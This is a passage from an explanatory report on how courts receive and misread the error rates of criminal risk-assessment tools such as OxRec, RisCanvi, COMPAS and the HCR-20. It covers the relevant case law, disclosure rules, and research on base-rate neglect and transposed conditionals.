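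A court that excluded all group evidence would have to exclude much more than risk scores. Experts could no longer describe the usual symptoms of schizophrenia or the conditions that make eyewitnesses unreliable. Judges would still generalise about people like the defendant, but from their own assumptions, with no expert to correct them.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Diaz v. United States*. An expert had testified that most drug couriers who cross the border know what is in their car. The defendant's own knowledge was the main issue, and the dissent asked how evidence about other couriers could be relevant to it. The majority allowed the testimony because it was not directly about the defendant's state of mind. Slobogin agrees with that result and adds that the testimony was plainly useful for deciding what the defendant knew.

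This is a convincing answer to judges who would exclude all group data, but it does not make every group figure relevant. The people in the study still have to resemble the defendant, and the expert has to describe the result as a fact about those people. Slobogin accepts Cooke and Michie's view that nobody can confidently predict whether a particular person will offend. An expert can say that about 5% of similar people with this rating reoffended violently within a year, but should not say that the defendant will not reoffend.

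### Equally accurate models that disagree

A defendant might also have received a different rating from another model that was just as accurate overall. Singh and Castillo tested how often this would happen in Catalonia, where prison staff have used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool combines 43 factors into a low, medium or high rating, which judges consider when deciding on parole. It predicts whether someone will return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime.

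In one study of 1,881 people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed 84% of those who returned to prison when each rating was treated as a yes-or-no prediction. An outside audit by Dribia in 2024 had also reported a high false-negative rate, and different false-positive rates for Spaniards and foreigners.

RisCanvi wrongly flagged only 5% of the people who did not return to prison, so its main weakness was that it flagged very few people. Based on the published rates, about 27% of the people it did not flag went back to prison, compared with 29% of everyone released. Knowing that RisCanvi had not flagged a prisoner would therefore have told a judge very little. A prisoner it did flag had a better than even chance of returning.

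Singh and Castillo then built new models from the records of thousands of earlier releases. They collected 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and compared their predictions for the people released in 2019. On average, any two models agreed about 91% of the people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70%. For the rest, the rating depended on which model someone chose. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

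Two models can miss the same share of offenders but miss different people, so an overall error rate does not show whether a person's rating depends on which model was used. The defence could reasonably ask how close the client's score was to the cut-off, because a score far from it would probably have led to the same rating under any of the models.

Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suspect they found less partly because they accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score and error rates were similar across groups.

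They propose giving each prisoner in the disputed cases the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The next table compares this rule with RisCanvi and the basic version of their scoring system for the people released in 2019.

| | Missed (false-negative rate) | Wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84% | 5% |
| Basic scoring system | 17% | 43% |
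| Lowest score from 78 models | 31% | 28% |

Compared with the basic system, the lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people who stayed out of prison and missed about 80 more who returned.

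## What courts are told about error, and what the law requires

A judge can allow for a risk tool's mistakes only if someone in the case brings them up. Standard reports give the defendant's result but leave out how many future offenders the tool misses. Lawyers seldom ask about these misses, and the legal rules that mention error do not specify which kind.

### What the report contains

The simplest report is a label. An HCR-20 assessment ends in a rating of low, moderate or high, and the PSA's violence flag is either present or absent. Clinicians and lawyers tend to prefer labels to numbers, according to *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022), a review of how courts use the tool's current version and its predecessor.

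Some judges receive a recommendation based on the tool's score. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) describes a policy, written by the courts, the sheriff, the district attorney and others, that translates the PSA score into a recommendation to the judge. The PSA's false-negative rate does not apply to these recommendations, because the policy has its own rules about whom to release.

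COMPAS scores rank defendants from one to ten by dividing a comparison group into tenths, so a score of 8 places a defendant in the eighth tenth from the bottom. A rank is easy to mistake for a probability. In the Swedish test of OxRec, 566 of every 1,000 released prisoners had a predicted risk below 10%, so a prisoner with a predicted risk of exactly 10% would rank above about 57% of them. Reporting that rank would be accurate, but it would sound far more alarming than reporting the 10% risk.

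Other reports give a probability or the reoffending rate of people with similar scores. The HCR-20 review found several cases in which the assessor had added up the item scores and quoted a rate from a study. One report told the court that people with similar scores "reoffended at a rate of 93% over 7.5 years in the community". Like a positive predictive value, that figure can't show how many reoffenders had lower scores. The HCR-20 has no official norms, and its manual tells assessors to describe risk in words. The defence lawyers in these cases did not object to the numbers.

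A narrative report explains why the person has been violent, describes how it might happen again and suggests ways to prevent it. The current HCR-20 includes these steps before the final rating. A good narrative may be more useful than a label to a judge choosing release conditions, but researchers cannot count it as right or wrong unless it ends in a rating. In practice, many reports also leave out parts of the method. The HCR-20 review cites a 2015 study by Storey and colleagues in which most presentence reports failed to document or discuss risk factors, scenarios and management strategies in concrete terms.

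None of these forms includes a false-negative rate. A judge who is given a probability or a group rate, rather than a label or a rank, at least learns how often people with the defendant's result offend. There seems to be no documented judgment in which a court mistook an AUC for the percentage of predictions that were correct, although nobody appears to have searched for one systematically.

### How often lawyers challenge the HCR-20

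*Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* also reports a search of case-law databases in seven countries, mostly from 2013 onwards. The search found 546 cases that mentioned the HCR-20, including 175 Australian, 161 Canadian and 127 Dutch cases. Lawyers challenged the assessment in 22 of them (4%). Thirteen of the challenges were to the tool, and nine were to the assessor or how the assessment was done. No court ruled the assessment inadmissible.

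An earlier American search by Cox and colleagues, covering 2010 to 2016, found that lawyers had challenged the HCR-20 in 11 of 118 cases, usually because they doubted its validity for prisoners serving life sentences. A few challenges succeeded, but never because of the tool itself.

These counts are rough because the databases do not hold every judgment, a written judgment may leave out an objection that failed, and the researchers who coded the 546 cases did not check each other's coding. A judge can admit a report but give it little weight, so the lack of successful challenges does not show that judges believed every rating.

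All 22 challenges to assessments in this sample came from the defence. Prosecutors usually introduced the HCR-20, to show that someone was dangerous. A defence lawyer who faces a high rating wants to know how often high ratings are wrong. Only a prosecutor who faces a low rating has an obvious reason to ask how many offenders the tool misses. If other courts are similar, false negatives go unmentioned partly because neither side gains by raising them.

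### What Canadian judges ask of experts

To find out what questions judges themselves raise, Storey, Campbell and Hart collected 35 Canadian cases in which a judge had commented on expert evidence about violence risk. They coded the comments by whether they concerned the expert's qualifications, the procedure or the findings. Palo Alto University's *Judicial Preferences Regarding Expert Evidence in Violence Risk Assessment* summarises the results.

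The judges wanted trained, experienced experts who knew how their instrument worked and could explain how they had reached their conclusions. They also valued experts who said how much a conclusion depended on doubtful information and how it would change without that information. The HCR-20 review adds that they wanted to hear the probability and severity of the risk, including the worst case. Neither summary mentions judges asking for error rates.

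Three of the four judges who compared practical experience with formal training preferred experience, and pointed to the number of risk reports the expert had written. That number is a poor guide to accuracy because, as Slobogin notes, clinicians do not usually find out whether their predictions came true. An expert could write hundreds of reports without learning that several of the people rated low risk later attacked someone.

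The researchers included a case only if the judge commented on the evidence, so the 35 cases are not a random sample. They leave out judges who said nothing because they were satisfied or did not know what to ask.

### *Barefoot* and cross-examination

The US Supreme Court directly considered wrong predictions of violence in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Thomas Barefoot had murdered a police officer in Texas, where a jury could impose a death sentence only if it found that the defendant would probably be violent again. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be, and one put the chance at 100%. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that long-term predictions of violence were wrong two times out of three.

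The majority upheld the use of the testimony. It observed that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, only most of the time. It trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak predictions and help the jury "separate the wheat from the chaff".

The best-known error rate in this area of law, "wrong two times out of three", covers only people whom psychiatrists had called dangerous, as they had called Barefoot. It doesn't measure how many violent people they had called safe.

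Slobogin gives three reasons to doubt that cross-examination will expose a method's errors. Most defendants in these cases are poor, and neither side has much money for expert consultants. Questioning two witnesses is a clumsy way to bring out the results of many studies, some of which the witnesses may not know. And a judge who hears one expert from each side may think scientists are evenly divided even when 99 out of 100 agree. Lawyers call this the "99:1 problem".

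The side that hires an expert can also affect the rating. In a 2013 experiment by Murrie and colleagues, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. A low rating from a defence expert may therefore be wrong more often than published studies suggest, because the researchers in those studies usually had no client.

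### The error rate in *Daubert*

Ten years after *Barefoot*, the Supreme Court made judges responsible for checking scientific evidence before a jury hears it. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) was a damages suit over birth defects that the plaintiffs blamed on a drug. The court listed several things for a judge to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the expert's method;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
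- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how experts apply it;
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

The list includes an error rate but does not define it. For OxRec's one-year predictions in Sweden, a lawyer could choose whichever of five error rates suits the client, from 5% (the share of low ratings that were wrong) to 79% (the share of high ratings that were wrong). An expert who reports only an AUC has not given an error rate.

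*Daubert* often does not apply where courts use risk tools. Most of the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings, and Slobogin reports that many courts also ignore the rules in commitment cases. The usual justification is that a judge, unlike a jury, can be trusted to give weak evidence its proper weight. Slobogin calls this highly contestable and finds it odd that the law protects a company's money from unreliable science more carefully than it protects a defendant's liberty.

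The HCR-20 review reports that Canada and most American states require evidence that a method is reliable, whereas England, Wales, Australia and some American states admit a method if it rests on an established and generally accepted body of knowledge. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had failed in its legal duty by relying on tools without checking that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Because that duty falls on the prison service, it applies even when no lawyer objects in court.

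Much of the American law written specifically for these tools concerns fairness. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that statutes and regulations often govern which facts about a person a tool may use, or how its results may differ between groups. A tool could satisfy either kind of rule and still fail to flag most future offenders of every race and sex.

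### The written cautions in *Loomis*

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in *Loomis*, it ordered that every presentence report containing one carry written cautions:

1. The company that makes COMPAS treats it as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
2. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
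3. Some studies have asked whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
4. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
5. Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

None of the cautions mentions offenders whom the tool rates low. The third concerns people rated too high, and the second and fourth concern accuracy in general. Yet the first use of COMPAS that the court approved was to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and a judge who does that relies on low scores being right. The cautions also contain no numbers, so a judge can't tell from them how much to doubt a score.

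Slobogin objects that the court recognised the lack of local validation but still let judges use the scores. The court also accepted the company's claim to secrecy, which makes it harder for a defendant to find out what kind of people the tool was tested on. He argues that this contradicts *Daubert*'s requirement that evidence fit the case, which Wisconsin has adopted by statute. But in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal case in New York, an outside expert was able to examine COMPAS under strict confidentiality terms.

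### A withheld study in Australia

In Australia, the government withheld evidence about a tool's accuracy. Abdul Nacer Benbrika had led a terrorist group in Melbourne, and when his 15-year sentence ended in 2020, the government asked the Supreme Court of Victoria to keep him in prison as a continuing danger. Expert evidence drew on the VERA-2R, a structured professional judgment tool for violent extremism.

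The government had by then commissioned a study of the tool from Emily Corner and Helen Taylor at the Australian National University. They concluded that the evidence behind the tool was too weak to expect it to predict better than chance. The government did not disclose the study to Benbrika's lawyers, and the court ordered his detention for three more years.

The ruling in *Barefoot* relies on the other side being able to find and expose a method's weaknesses. Benbrika's lawyers could not question an expert about a study they had never seen. They would have used it to challenge a rating that counted against him, but if a tool predicts no better than chance, its low ratings are no more reliable than its high ones.

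The false-negative rate of such a tool would be hard to estimate even with full disclosure, because few people commit terrorist offences after release. If six of 200 released prisoners did so, each one the tool missed would add 17 percentage points to the measured rate.

### California's validation reports

California has tried to make the accuracy of risk tools public before any hearing. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires local agencies that use a risk tool before trial to validate it at least once every three years, with recent local data if possible. They must publish the validation studies, the items in the tool and the weight of each item. The 2019 text set a first deadline of January 2021, but the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives it as July 2021.

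Under this law, to "validate" a tool means to measure its "accuracy and reliability" and any bias by sex, race or ethnicity. The law does not specify how to measure accuracy, so an agency could publish only an AUC.

A different part of the law is more useful. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, has to publish yearly figures on state-funded programmes. They include the share of released people at each risk level who were not charged with a new offence. For people rated low, that is the negative predictive value. The council must also publish how many people were at each risk level and what the courts decided about them. Together, the figures should allow a reader to estimate the false-negative rate, as in this hypothetical county:

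| Risk level | People released | Not charged with a new offence | Number charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 90% | 600 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 80% | 600 |
| High | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 85% | 1,500 |

A person rated low has a 10% chance of a new charge. The tool missed 600 of the 1,500 people charged if a medium rating counts as high, a false-negative rate of 40%, and 1,200 of them, or 80%, if a medium rating counts as low.

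The estimate leaves out everyone the courts kept in jail, and it combines all new offences unless the council separates violent ones. The law requires the figures to be posted on a website but does not require anyone to give them to the judge, so a bail judge in this county would learn of the 40% only if a lawyer had done the calculation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to disclose how accurate those systems are. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that police and similar authorities use to assess how likely someone is to offend or reoffend. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the developer's instructions to state the system's "level of accuracy, including its metrics" and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how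 well the system performs for particular groups.

The developer chooses the metrics, and reporting a high AUC without a false-negative rate might be enough to comply. The EU has reason to leave this open, because the same article covers systems ranging from exam scoring to border control. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls it inherently difficult to find general criteria that are still useful for such different systems. Technical standards for risk tools could fill the gap by requiring developers to report sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off in use.

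According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

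The information goes to the organisation that uses the tool, which for OxRec in the Netherlands would be the probation service. Article 13 does not require that organisation to pass the figures on to the judge or the defendant.

It is also unclear which tools the Act covers. The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec was an AI system but that three tools for sexual offending, including a revised Static-99, were not. It counted OxRec because a computer had worked out the tool's weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, much as machine-learning systems learn from examples. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this reasoning persuasive at first sight but point out that the method is a standard statistical technique from the 1970s in which people choose the factors and the computer only sets their weights. Another scholar, Van Dijck,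 had concluded from an earlier draft of the Act that it would cover both OxRec and the Static-99.

If the inspectorate is right, Dutch courts could receive two scores about the same man and the Act would require accuracy figures for only one of them. The requirement would presumably not apply to a paper form such as the HCR-20 either, since a person decides the final rating. Courts have just as much need to know how many offenders the exempt tools miss.

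### A stalled American rule on AI evidence

American judges have been working on a narrower measure, the proposed Federal Rule 707, which would apply the *Daubert* tests in Rule 702 to a computer's output when no expert presents it. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a witness who merely operates a program, and such a witness may know nothing about the program's reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

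In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and to keep studying it. The latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would also require notice to the other side. A second committee sent the rule back for more work in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

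The draft rule's title limits it to evidence "Presented at Trial". Judges see PSA scores at bail hearings and COMPAS scores at sentencing, so the rule would not apply to either even if it were in force. Its definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations, does seem broad enough to include the PSA.

### Slobogin's proposal

Slobogin would apply the rules of evidence to every hearing about risk. A legislature, agency or appeal court, rather than individual judges, would rule on a tool's general accuracy for the whole jurisdiction. A university or government institute with no ties to the developer would help review the research. The ruling would stand like a legal precedent until new data from regular audits justified another look.

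The reviewers would examine how well the tool separates high-risk from low-risk people, whether its probabilities match actual outcomes, whether the evidence is up to date and whether different assessors reach the same rating. The judge in each case would decide whether the assessor had the facts right, scored the tool properly and had good grounds for any adjustment.

One objection is that trial judges know the case best, and the Supreme Court has told appeal courts to defer to them on expert evidence. Slobogin replies that a tool's general accuracy does not change from one defendant to the next, so hundreds of judges need not decide it separately. For those who think the plan departs too far from the adversarial process, he suggests having a court-appointed expert present the research first, then letting both sides challenge it. That would help with the 99:1 problem at less cost, but each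 court would still have to repeat the work.

Central approval also carries a risk that Slobogin does not discuss, because a mistake by the reviewers would affect every court in the jurisdiction. Dutch courts received faulty OxRec results for seven years from software that one national service had adopted. This suggests that the audits would matter more than the original approval. Auditors would need to test the software as well as read the studies.

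His list of what reviewers should examine also omits the share of offenders a tool misses at the cut-off that courts will use, although it includes the AUC and calibration. Reviewers with access to the data could easily add that figure.

Slobogin proposes fixed wording for expert testimony. An expert could not say that a defendant will reoffend, or is "likely" to, without evidence for the word. With an actuarial tool, the expert would describe a group that shares the defendant's characteristics and give the percentage range of members who commit a certain type of offence within a certain period without certain interventions. For a Swedish prisoner whom OxRec rated low, the expert might say, "He resembles a group of released prisoners, 4% to 6% of whom were convicted of a new violent crime within a year." That range is the false omission rate with its margin of error.

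A sceptic might object, much as the dissenting justices did in *Diaz*, that the careful wording is a pretence because the judge will apply the group's figure to the defendant anyway. Slobogin answers that an expert can know what is true of most members of a group without knowing whether it is true of a particular member. Experiments could test whether the wording changes what judges conclude.

Slobogin's rule for structured professional judgment is harder to accept. The expert could describe what would raise or lower the person's risk but could not call it low, moderate or high unless research tied those words to probabilities or some other identifiable standard. The label may be the most informative part of the assessment. The HCR-20 review cites a 2014 summary of 17 studies that examined both the item scores and the assessor's final rating, and the final rating improved on the scores in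 15 of them. One of the tool's authors led that summary, so independent studies would be more convincing, but a ban could still discard useful information. To meet Slobogin's exception, researchers could follow people whom assessors had rated low and publish the share who offended. An expert could then use the word "low" and give the court that figure with it.

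## Why readers reverse sensitivity and overlook base rates

A court can misread a correct figure. A reader who learns that a tool rated 76% of violent reoffenders as high risk can easily conclude that 76% of people rated high risk will reoffend violently. If the reader also forgets how few people reoffend, they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### The transposed conditional

Readers who make this mistake, called the transposed conditional, confuse the share of reoffenders who were rated high risk with the share of people rated high risk who reoffended. OxRec rated 91 of the 120 Swedish reoffenders (76%) as high risk, but those 91 were only 21% of the 434 people with that rating.

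The false-negative rate is just as easy to reverse, and so are specificity and the false-positive rate.

| True statement about OxRec | Reversed version | Correct figure for the reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| 76% of reoffenders had a high rating | 76% of people with a high rating reoffend | 21% |
| 24% of reoffenders had a low rating | 24% of people with a low rating reoffend | 5% |
| 61% of non-reoffenders had a low rating | 61% of people with a low rating do not reoffend | 95% |
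| 39% of non-reoffenders had a high rating | 39% of people with a high rating do not reoffend | 79% |

All four reversed figures make the defendant look more dangerous than the correct ones do. For the first two rows, the size of the error depends on a simple ratio:

correct figure = reversed figure × (number who reoffend / number with that rating)

If 76% of the 120 reoffenders are among the 434 people rated high, then 76% × 120/434 = 21% of people rated high reoffend. The other 24% of reoffenders are among the 566 people rated low, so 24% × 120/566 = 5% of people rated low reoffend. Readers can swap the share of reoffenders who got a rating with the share of people with that rating who reoffend without error only if the number of reoffenders equals the number of people with the rating.

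When a tool flags very few people, readers who reverse its sensitivity underestimate the risk of those it flags. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, flagged only 16% of the prisoners who later returned to prison, yet more than half of those it flagged did return. A judge who mistook the 16% for the share of flagged prisoners who returned would think a flagged prisoner much less likely to return than he was.

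### Base-rate neglect

A reader who kept the base rate in mind could catch both main errors. If 76% of the 434 people rated high reoffended, that would be 330 people. If 24% of the 566 rated low did, that would be 136. Both figures are impossible because only 120 people reoffended in total.

Base-rate neglect alone can also produce a wrong answer. Someone who ignores the base rate in effect treats reoffending and not reoffending as equally likely, and compares only how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get a high rating. For OxRec, that gives 76 / (76 + 39) = 66%.

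| Estimated chance of violent reoffending | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21% | 5% |
| Reader ignores the base rate | 66% | 28% |
| Reader reverses the percentage | 76% | 24% |

Most people don't ignore base rates completely. In an experiment with abstract problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found that about 5% of predictions ignored the base rate and 12% used it correctly. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (giving it full weight), the average participant scored 0.45. More than half of the predictions fell outside the range between ignoring the base rate and using it correctly, so neglect alone can't explain them.

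### Misleading words and the judge's point of view

The technical terms make reversal easier. In ordinary English, a sensitive alarm goes off readily, and a judge could not tell from the word that sensitivity leaves out false alarms. "Specific" might suggest a finding about this particular defendant, which some judges have demanded, but specificity is calculated from everyone who did not reoffend. "Accurate" could refer to almost any statistic in this field.

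The word "reliable" causes similar confusion. Prakken (2021), in *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, gives the example of a drug test that is "99% reliable", meaning it correctly identifies 99% of users and 99% of non-users. Suppose 500 people in a population of 100,000 use the drug. The test is positive for 495 of them and for 995 non-users, so someone who tests positive has only a 33% chance of being a user. Lawyers and scientists also use the word differently. Slobogin notes that in the American rules of evidence "reliable" means what scientists call "valid", whereas social scientists use it to mean consistent. An expert who calls a risk tool reliable may mean only that two assessors would give the same rating.

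Judges face the added difficulty of knowing a person's result but not whether it is correct. In Prakken's example, the court knows that the driver is among the 1,490 people who tested positive, but not whether he is one of the users. A judge with a high OxRec rating knows that the defendant is among the 434, but cannot yet tell whether the defendant is among the 120 whom sensitivity describes. It is therefore natural to apply the percentage to the 434 instead.

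Prakken found what looks like this error in a 2014 Dutch criminal judgment. An expert had testified that a random Dutch car had a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching the tyre tracks at the crime scene. The court took this as a 1 in 5,000 chance that another car had made the tracks, and inferred that the accused's car very probably had. If there are five million Dutch cars, about 1,000 others would match, so the probability that the accused's car made the tracks would be about 0.1%, based on the tracks alone. The court might still have been right about the car, because other evidence can reduce the number of possible cars. With 500 possible cars, the probability would be about 91%.

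### Eddy's mammography problem

The best-known evidence on these errors comes from medicine. In 1982 David Eddy reported asking 100 physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer. He gave them a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Ninety-five of them answered between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 7.7%.

The calculation for 1,000 women is:

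1. Ten women have cancer, and eight of them test positive.
2. The other 990 do not have cancer, and about 95 of them test positive.
3. Of the 103 women who test positive, eight have cancer, which is 7.8%.

Eddy thought most of the physicians had confused sensitivity with positive predictive value. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, points out that ignoring the base rate would give an answer of 89%, while reversing the sensitivity would give 80%. The second figure is closer to what the physicians said, which supports Eddy's explanation.

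However, Eddy's study was informal and he did not specify which physicians he had asked, according to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*. Gigerenzer later wrote that when the two psychologists gave German doctors a similar problem, the answers varied widely and the most common was 90%. Not every wrong answer came from reversal. The director of a university clinic added the sensitivity to the false-positive rate and got 90%, then remarked, "Oh, what nonsense."

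Other medical studies found that doctors and students struggle with base rates. Casscells and colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that a person who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. The correct answer is about 2% if the test detects every case. Eleven people gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. In a German survey by Windeler and Köbberling, only 13 of 50 doctors realised that a positive result is more likely to be right when the disease is more common.

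These problems all concern positive results, which correspond to high ratings, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would interpret a low rating or a false-negative rate.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) tested how 144 undergraduates reasoned about a criminal case. A man in a ski mask had robbed a liquor store, and police arrested a suspect whose hair matched a hair in the mask. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have matching hair, which is about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

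The researchers looked for two errors. In the *prosecutor's fallacy*, someone subtracts the 2% match rate from 100% and concludes that the suspect is 98% likely to be guilty, regardless of the other evidence. In the *defence attorney's fallacy*, someone dismisses the match because thousands of other people would match too.

| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000 in the city" |
|---|---|---|
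| Prosecutor's fallacy | 16 of 72 (22%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Defence attorney's fallacy | 6 of 72 (8%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The two groups had the same information, but the wording changed their estimate of guilt by 19 percentage points. The difference in the defence attorney's fallacy was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 73 students read about a murder suspect who had the killer's blood type, found in 1% of people. Before the blood test, a detective had put the chance of guilt at 10%. The students read an argument for each fallacy. Fifty accepted the defence argument, 21 accepted the prosecution argument, and 16 rejected both. By Bayes' rule the detective should have raised his estimate to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%.

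Most students therefore gave the match too little weight, whereas someone who neglects the base rate should give new evidence too much weight. The students read short written summaries and did not discuss the case as a jury would, so the experiments can't show how often either fallacy changes a verdict.

A lawyer could make either argument about a risk rating. The prosecutor's fallacy for OxRec would be to say, "Only 39% of people who stay out of trouble get a high rating, so there is a 61% chance that this man will reoffend." The physicians in Eddy's study made a slightly different error by giving the sensitivity itself as the answer. The correct figure for OxRec is 21%.

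A high rating raises the probability of reoffending from 12% to 21%. Calling it meaningless because 343 of the 434 people who got one did not reoffend would be the defence attorney's fallacy. A low rating lowers the probability from 12% to 5%, but a prosecutor could make the same mistake by dismissing it because 29 people who got one reoffended.

### Why people make these errors

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people estimate probabilities with mental shortcuts. When people guess whether a man is a lawyer or an engineer, for example, they consider how much he resembles each and give too little weight to how many of each there are. A judge might likewise compare a defendant with a typical violent offender and overlook how rarely people with a similar record commit violence.

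Their best-known evidence is a problem about a hit-and-run by a taxi. In a city where 15% of taxis are blue and the rest are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80%, but the correct answer is 41%, as *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* recounts. The result shows that people underuse the base rate, but it doesn't show why, because ignoring the base rate and reversing the witness's accuracy both lead to 80%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, also object that the shortcut was still too vaguely defined to explain why people neglect base rates in some problems and not in others.

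Separate evidence also suggests that people reverse percentages. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* describes work by Villejoubert and Mandel in which people judged the chance that something was true and the chance that it was false. The two answers should have added up to 100%, but they totalled more or less than that in the way reversing the figures would predict. With OxRec, someone who reversed both figures would give a person with a high rating a 76% chance of reoffending and a 39% chance of not reoffending, a total of 115%.

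Gigerenzer and Hoffrage blame the format of the numbers. A percentage such as 76% doesn't show how many people it describes, so a reader has to combine it with the base rate through several multiplications. A reader given counts only has to compare 91 with 434. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report that the share of correct answers from Austrian students rose from 16% to 46% when only the format changed, from percentages to counts. This is strong evidence that format contributes to the errors, but more than half of the answers were still wrong even with counts.

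Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also suggest that human minds evolved to work with counts. The experiments support this idea less, because students also did better (28%) with percentages that needed less calculation. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of this debate, finds general agreement that showing which groups are part of others helps.

People use base rates more often when they have no accuracy figure to confuse with the answer. *Physician and nonphysician estimates of positive predictive value* asked general practitioners and people with business degrees about positive mammograms, without giving them the test's sensitivity or specificity. Of the doctors, 88% correctly judged that a positive result is more likely to mean cancer when a woman is having the test for diagnosis than in routine screening, where cancer is rarer. So did 46% of the business graduates.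 Both groups still underestimated the difference in probability. The doctors' average estimate was 27 percentage points, but the actual difference was at least 55.

A third explanation is that people reason about causes and struggle to use a number that doesn't fit their causal account. In the taxi problem, people use the base rate if the problem links it to the accident. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, cite one study in which explaining the causes reduced base-rate neglect and another in which it did not make answers more accurate. In their own experiments, based on an English case about suspected child abuse, participants generally changed their estimates in the right direction but not by the right amount. Participants' different beliefs about what had caused the child's symptoms explained only part of the error.

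Some people may have good reasons to distrust a base rate. Mandel argues that a woman with several known risk factors for breast cancer would be wrong to start from the average for her age. Shengelia and Lagnado add that jurors may treat a disputed base rate as evidence against the side that fails to support it. A judge who knows a defendant has made serious threats could reasonably start from a figure above 12%.

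This defence can't justify reversing the percentages. With OxRec's error rates, a high rating would mean a 76% chance of violence only if the base rate were about 62%, and a low rating would mean a 24% chance only if it were about 45%. A judge who believed both figures would be assuming two different base rates for the same population. Distrust also doesn't explain the 2024 experiment, in which people gave base rates less than half their proper weight in abstract problems that offered little reason to doubt them.

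People may also judge how strongly a result supports a conclusion when they are asked how probable the conclusion is, as *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* argues. A positive result can be strong evidence of a rare disease and still leave the disease unlikely. This is a plausible philosophical argument, not an experimental result.

Of these explanations, number format has the clearest experimental support, because answers improved when researchers changed the format. Several causes probably operate together. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that neither base-rate neglect nor reversal fully explained radiologists' errors in interpreting the output of software that looks for signs of disease. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) argues for a second type of base-rate neglect and describes a planned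 experiment to test it.

### Experts make the same mistakes

Thompson and Schumann began their research partly because an experienced prosecutor insisted to one of them that the prosecutor's fallacy was correct. Eddy found medical textbooks and journals that confused sensitivity with positive predictive value. Even *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, a paper about errors of this kind, defines the true positive rate as the probability that a patient has cancer given a positive diagnosis, which is actually the positive predictive value.

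Slobogin makes the same mistake when he describes the AUC graph in his 2026 article. He defines the true positive rate (sensitivity) as "the rate at which people designated high risk recidivate". For OxRec, that definition gives a true positive rate of 21% instead of 76%, and his matching definition of the false-positive rate gives 79% instead of 39%.

The error appears only in two short definitions in brackets. Slobogin explains the AUC correctly in the same paragraph, and his legal argument does not depend on those definitions. His proposed wording for expert testimony also states the percentage the right way round.

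## Tests of judges, lawyers and jurors

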